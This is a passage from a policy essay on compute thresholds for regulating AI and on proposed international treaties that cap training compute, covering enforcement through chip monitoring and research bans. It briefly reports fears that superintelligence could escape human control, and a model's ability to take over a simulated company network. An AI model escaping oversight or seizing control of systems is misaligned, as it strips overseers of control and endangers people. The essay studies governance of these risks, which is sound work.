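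Hooker recommends a **composite index** of risk, which combines several measures of performance so that the result doesn't depend on any one of them. But someone has to set the weights, and there is no record of past disasters from which to work them out. An index that gives most weight to compute would miss DeepSeek-V3, while one that gives most weight to benchmark scores would include it. The EU's Annex XIII avoids weights by listing criteria and leaving the judgement to the Commission. This is more flexible but harder for developers to predict.

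### A threshold that moves

Erben and colleagues suggest raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, to keep the EU focused on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The compute used for frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year, so each review would have to allow for it doubling before the next.

Another version sets the threshold automatically, for instance at a tenth of the largest known run. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, which fits the target well. Erben and colleagues worry that developers couldn't plan ahead, and that a leading company could influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose a large run. Hooker proposes using a percentile of the models released each year, but the number covered would also depend on which models are counted. The top 5% of the 324 models that Epoch AI knew of above 10^23 FLOP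 would be 16 models, while the top 5% of the 156 that it considered notable would be 8.

A threshold that moves with the largest known training run solves the problem of covering too many models. The largest known run is 5×10^26 FLOP, so a threshold set at a tenth of that would be 5×10^25 and would no longer cover GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 405B. But it would still miss capable models trained with less compute. DeepSeek-V3 would not have been covered even when it was new, because the threshold would have been at least 3.8×10^24 FLOP, a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's compute, and DeepSeek-V3 used less than that.

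The threshold also very quickly stops covering models that have only older abilities. Suppose that each year the threshold rises 4.5-fold and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third. An ability that first appears exactly at the threshold needs only 1/13.5 of the threshold's compute a year later. Erben and colleagues accept this and want other rules to deal with abilities that have spread. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort.

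Their proposal has a more awkward problem at the frontier. They warn that thresholds would stop working if developers kept improving existing models through post-training that takes little compute, instead of training larger ones, and in 2025 they saw no sign of this. But Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5, released a few months later, took less compute than GPT-4.5, which it estimates took 6.4×10^25 FLOP. If Epoch is right on both counts, a threshold of 10^26 would have missed one of the most capable models in the world when it was released, while the existing threshold of 10^25 probably caught it. This is a reason to set the threshold well below the compute used in the largest training run, even if that means examining more than 20 models.

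### Where the sides agree

None of the main defenders of compute thresholds wants compute to determine a developer's final obligations. Pistillo and colleagues call it "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and Heim and Koessler would let developers drop precautions that testing shows are unnecessary. They also think most AI rules should not depend on compute. For example, discrimination in hiring calls for rules about hiring, and copyright law should apply to models of every size.

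The critics mostly want to change thresholds rather than abolish them. Hooker's percentile is still a threshold, and Cohere asks for additional measures and clearer counting of compute. Ball considers compute a reasonable way to identify the models that the four largest companies will train over the next couple of years, but not a basis for lasting law. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and want governments to be able to replace the measure as well as change the number.

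The remaining dispute is largely about priorities. Hooker notes that governments have few people with technical experience in AI. Because current models already cause harm, Hooker wants governments to say which future risks justify assigning those people to models that don't exist yet. Transformer argues that governments should look for catastrophic abilities before anyone can use them, and deal with today's harms through separate rules. Ball doubts that governments can control model development at all, and would rather they prepare institutions and laws for a world where capable AI is widely available.

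## Could a cap on training compute limit what AI can do?

A cap could delay some capabilities by months or years, but it would not block them permanently unless governments also stopped people from finding more efficient training methods. Several groups have proposed an international treaty to ban training above a fixed amount of compute. They mainly want to prevent superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task, because they fear it could escape human control and cause human extinction.

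### Caps from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing such a treaty, four of which name a threshold. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), the essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised 2025) and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025). Some also limit the speed of a computing cluster.

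| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Ban on clusters above (FLOP/s) | Licence or monitoring for clusters above (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 | | 1.6×10^16 (16 H100 chips) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | | | |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |

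The largest publicly known training run took about 5×10^26 FLOP. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would let developers double that, while a cap of 10^24 would prohibit a training run as large as DeepSeek-V3's.

Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP out of caution. They would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. They expect models trained with that much compute and current methods to be safe, and they want a margin because methods will have improved by the time a treaty takes effect.

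The proposed treaty's lower cap on post-training addresses models that already exist. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty can't recall those copies, but it can forbid large modifications to them. The cap still allows substantial post-training, since Nvidia's reasoning phase for Llama-Nemotron Ultra used only about as much compute as the cap permits.

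Miotti (2023) originally proposed a cap of 10^24 FLOP, "around the size of ChatGPT", in *Taking control*. *Taking control* argued that the risk of extinction comes mainly from building ever larger models, and it would have exempted only an international research institution. The cap in *A Narrow Path* is a thousand times higher, but that proposal also requires a licence for modifications that make a model more capable, however much compute they use.

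Aguirre wants caps on both training and operation, to keep AI from becoming too powerful or too fast. A cluster running at the 10^20 FLOP/s limit would reach the training cap of 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. At Miotti's limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, the same run would take a little over three years. Limits on speed also restrict inference compute, which a training cap does not.

Al Ramiah and colleagues are less definite than the table suggests. They say that regulatory proposals often cite 10^25 FLOP, and that crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny. They want an expert panel to revise the threshold whenever a model matches an earlier level of performance with less compute.

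### What sixteen chips can do in a year

Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. If 16 of them average 40% of that speed, they do

16 × (9.89×10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 6.3×10^15 FLOP/s

A cluster too small to be monitored can perform about 2×10^23 FLOP in a year, so it would pass the 10^22 FLOP monitoring threshold in about 18 days and reach the 10^24 FLOP cap in five years. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which cuts these times to 7.3 days and two years. The cluster's owner could therefore break the reporting rule within weeks, but would need years to break the ban on large training runs.

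The treaty's post-training ban is much easier to break. The same cluster reaches 10^23 FLOP in six months at the first speed and in about ten weeks at the second, so monitoring only larger clusters can't enforce the ban.

One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about 1.25×10^22 operations in a year. Dividing any compute cap by that figure gives the number of chips needed to reach the cap within a year, which is the size of cluster that inspectors would have to watch.

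| Limit (FLOP) | H100 chips needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|
| 10^27 | 80,000 |
| 10^25 | 800 |
| 10^24 | 80 |
| 10^23 | 8 |
| 10^22 | 1 |

A cluster of 80,000 chips is much harder to hide than one of 80. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, mainly from their cooling equipment, while 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container that looks unremarkable from outside. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the tools a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant counters on the chips, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use.

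### When a cap holds

Even perfect enforcement would not guarantee that a cap keeps a capability out of reach. A cap of T operations rules out a capability only while

C_min > T

where C_min is the least compute that can produce the capability with the best known methods. Those methods include post-training and learning from another model's outputs. C_min falls as researchers find better ones.

Nobody can observe C_min directly. A successful training run shows that C_min is no higher than the compute it used, but a failed run doesn't show that more compute is needed, because a better method might succeed with the same amount. In March 2023, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would have appeared to rule out a model as good as GPT-4, but 21 months later DeepSeek-V3 surpassed GPT-4 with a third of that limit.

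Every proposed cap would still allow training AI for several harmful uses. The racing drone Swift, face recognition and persuasive political messages all take well under 10^24 FLOP of training compute. The strictest cap would forbid training another model like Evo 2 unless the treaty's technical body granted an exemption, but Evo 2 itself is already public, and fine-tuning it takes much less compute.

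A training cap also does nothing about dangerous models that already exist. Scher and colleagues therefore want AI development to stop before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe when used. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would be more intrusive. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. A training cap is now too late to prevent AI from being able to take over a simulated company network, because Claude Mythos Preview can already do it. Anthropic could still restrict access to Mythos Preview, since it hasn't published the model's parameters.

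### What the brain suggests about the minimum

The human brain is one reason to think that C_min could eventually be quite low, even for very general abilities. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Ajeya Cotra, in a forecast for the same organisation, used an estimate of this kind to calculate how much computation a person's brain does while growing up. Thirty years is about 9.5×10^8 seconds, which gives

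10^15 × (9.5×10^8) ≈ 10^24 FLOP

This is also the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. If someone found a training method as efficient as human learning, a developer could reach human-level ability without exceeding the cap.

People also learn from far less text than language models do. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, about 70,000 times as many. The comparison isn't like-for-like, because people also learn from sight, touch and experience, but Scher and colleagues take the difference as a sign that much more data-efficient methods are possible.

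The figure of 10^24 is very uncertain. Carlsmith's main range for the brain is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over 30 years. The low end, 10^22, is the strictest proposal's monitoring threshold, and the high end, 10^26, is a tenth of Aguirre's cap. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), which proposes limiting an AI's hardware to keep it near human level, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of at most 10^17 operations per second for the brain.

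A more basic objection is that evolution shaped the structure and instincts of a child's brain over hundreds of millions of years. A developer who doesn't know how to copy that result may need far more compute to make up for it. Cotra estimated that repeating all of evolution's work would take about 10^41 FLOP, and gave the comparison with a single lifetime little weight in the final forecast. Training Llama 3.1 took 38 times the central estimate of compute for a lifetime, and the model still can't do everything a person can.

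The brain therefore provides little evidence about C_min today, because C_min depends on the methods people know. But it makes it hard to argue that a cap of 10^24 FLOP, let alone 10^27, would prevent human-level AI however much methods improved.

### Banning research as well

Scher and colleagues accept this and would also restrict research. They use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If a capability needs 80 H100s running for a year today, one H100 would be enough after about four years. At Scher's earlier median estimate of 16-fold a year, this would take less than 20 months. Eventually, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

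Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress at the average rate. A comparable advance in fine-tuning or inference could undermine the treaty with little warning, as could a different approach to AI that needs much less compute than neural networks.

A cap might slow research without a separate ban, since researchers need compute for experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who also worked on the treaty proposal, tested this idea by adding up the compute used for the experiments in the papers behind 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the improvements would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, roughly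 2×10^21 FLOP, or to hardware equal to eight H100s.

All the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4×10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 at 40% of its peak speed could do in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 improvements took a negligible number of operations because they did the same mathematics more efficiently, though testing some required many chips at once.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and work that companies keep secret, so they may understate how much a cap would slow research. Researchers with less compute would use it more carefully, though. The compute used to develop new improvements has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, then excluding improvements that need almost no compute, the typical one in 2028 will take around 10^24 FLOP, and a cap on experiments at that level could start to limit research. But the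 treaty's cap applies to each training run, so a researcher could still do any number of smaller experiments.

The proposed research ban covers better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Countries would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research. Inspectors could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list.

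This would affect many people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, while some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions have basic technical knowledge. Watching the companies' staff might be feasible. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that finding a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder.

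They also acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more. In the United States, a research ban would raise questions about free speech. The closest precedent is a 1946 law that automatically restricts information about nuclear weapons, but the government dropped a 1979 case that might have settled whether the law is constitutional.

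Scher and colleagues hope to limit the damage by allowing research on particular applications, such as medicine and drug discovery. Such research would be hard to separate from research on general models. The researchers who invented the transformer tested it mainly on translation, and it is now the basis for nearly all general models. An exemption for translation research might have allowed the transformer, and a rule strict enough to block it would also have held back translation.

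### Is a leaky cap still worth having?

A cap that eventually fails could still cause a useful delay. Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to wait for efficiency to improve a hundredfold, which takes about four years if efficiency triples each year and about 20 months if it improves 16-fold each year. A cap of 10^27 FLOP wouldn't delay that capability at all.

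Judging by the benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues, capping compute at the frontier would also slow further progress by almost half if research continued at the same pace.

How long a cap delays AI progress also depends on which countries join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They argue that a five-year global pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want the option of a much longer one because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. The delay has little value unless researchers make progress on safety during it.

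A leaky cap could also make things worse. Barnett notes that scarce compute would encourage researchers to look for methods that need less of it, which would lower C_min faster. And if companies keep making chips during the pause, a country that leaves the treaty could quickly train a very large model, using any better methods found in the meantime. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's council limit chip production. Destroying existing chips and shutting the factories would give other countries much more warning, perhaps a decade or more, but the world would lose the use of the AI it already has.

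Governments could also control large training runs without banning them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes risk assessments and eventually official approval before the largest runs. Companies and countries that refused to take part would lose access to advanced chips. Belfield concedes that the case for this system becomes much weaker if scaling laws fail, if algorithms improve greatly, or if developers learn to spread training over many sites. If scaling laws fail, the case for a cap would weaken too, because larger runs would no longer bring much new capability. Better algorithms and distributed training would make the cap easier to evade.

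An imperfect cap on training compute is easiest to justify for capabilities that still need far more compute than it allows, provided researchers or defenders can use the delay. This is why supporters of such a cap focus on superintelligence. But nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so the delay could last decades or only a few years.

### Do recent calls to slow down mention compute?

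The most prominent recent appeals don't centre on a compute cap. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The statement doesn't specify an amount of compute. Scher and colleagues offer their treaty as one way to implement such a ban.

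In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress at the frontier. The news agency ANI described three steps in his plan: outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with the general aim and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. None of the three steps is a compute limit, although companies or governments could include one in an agreement on pace.
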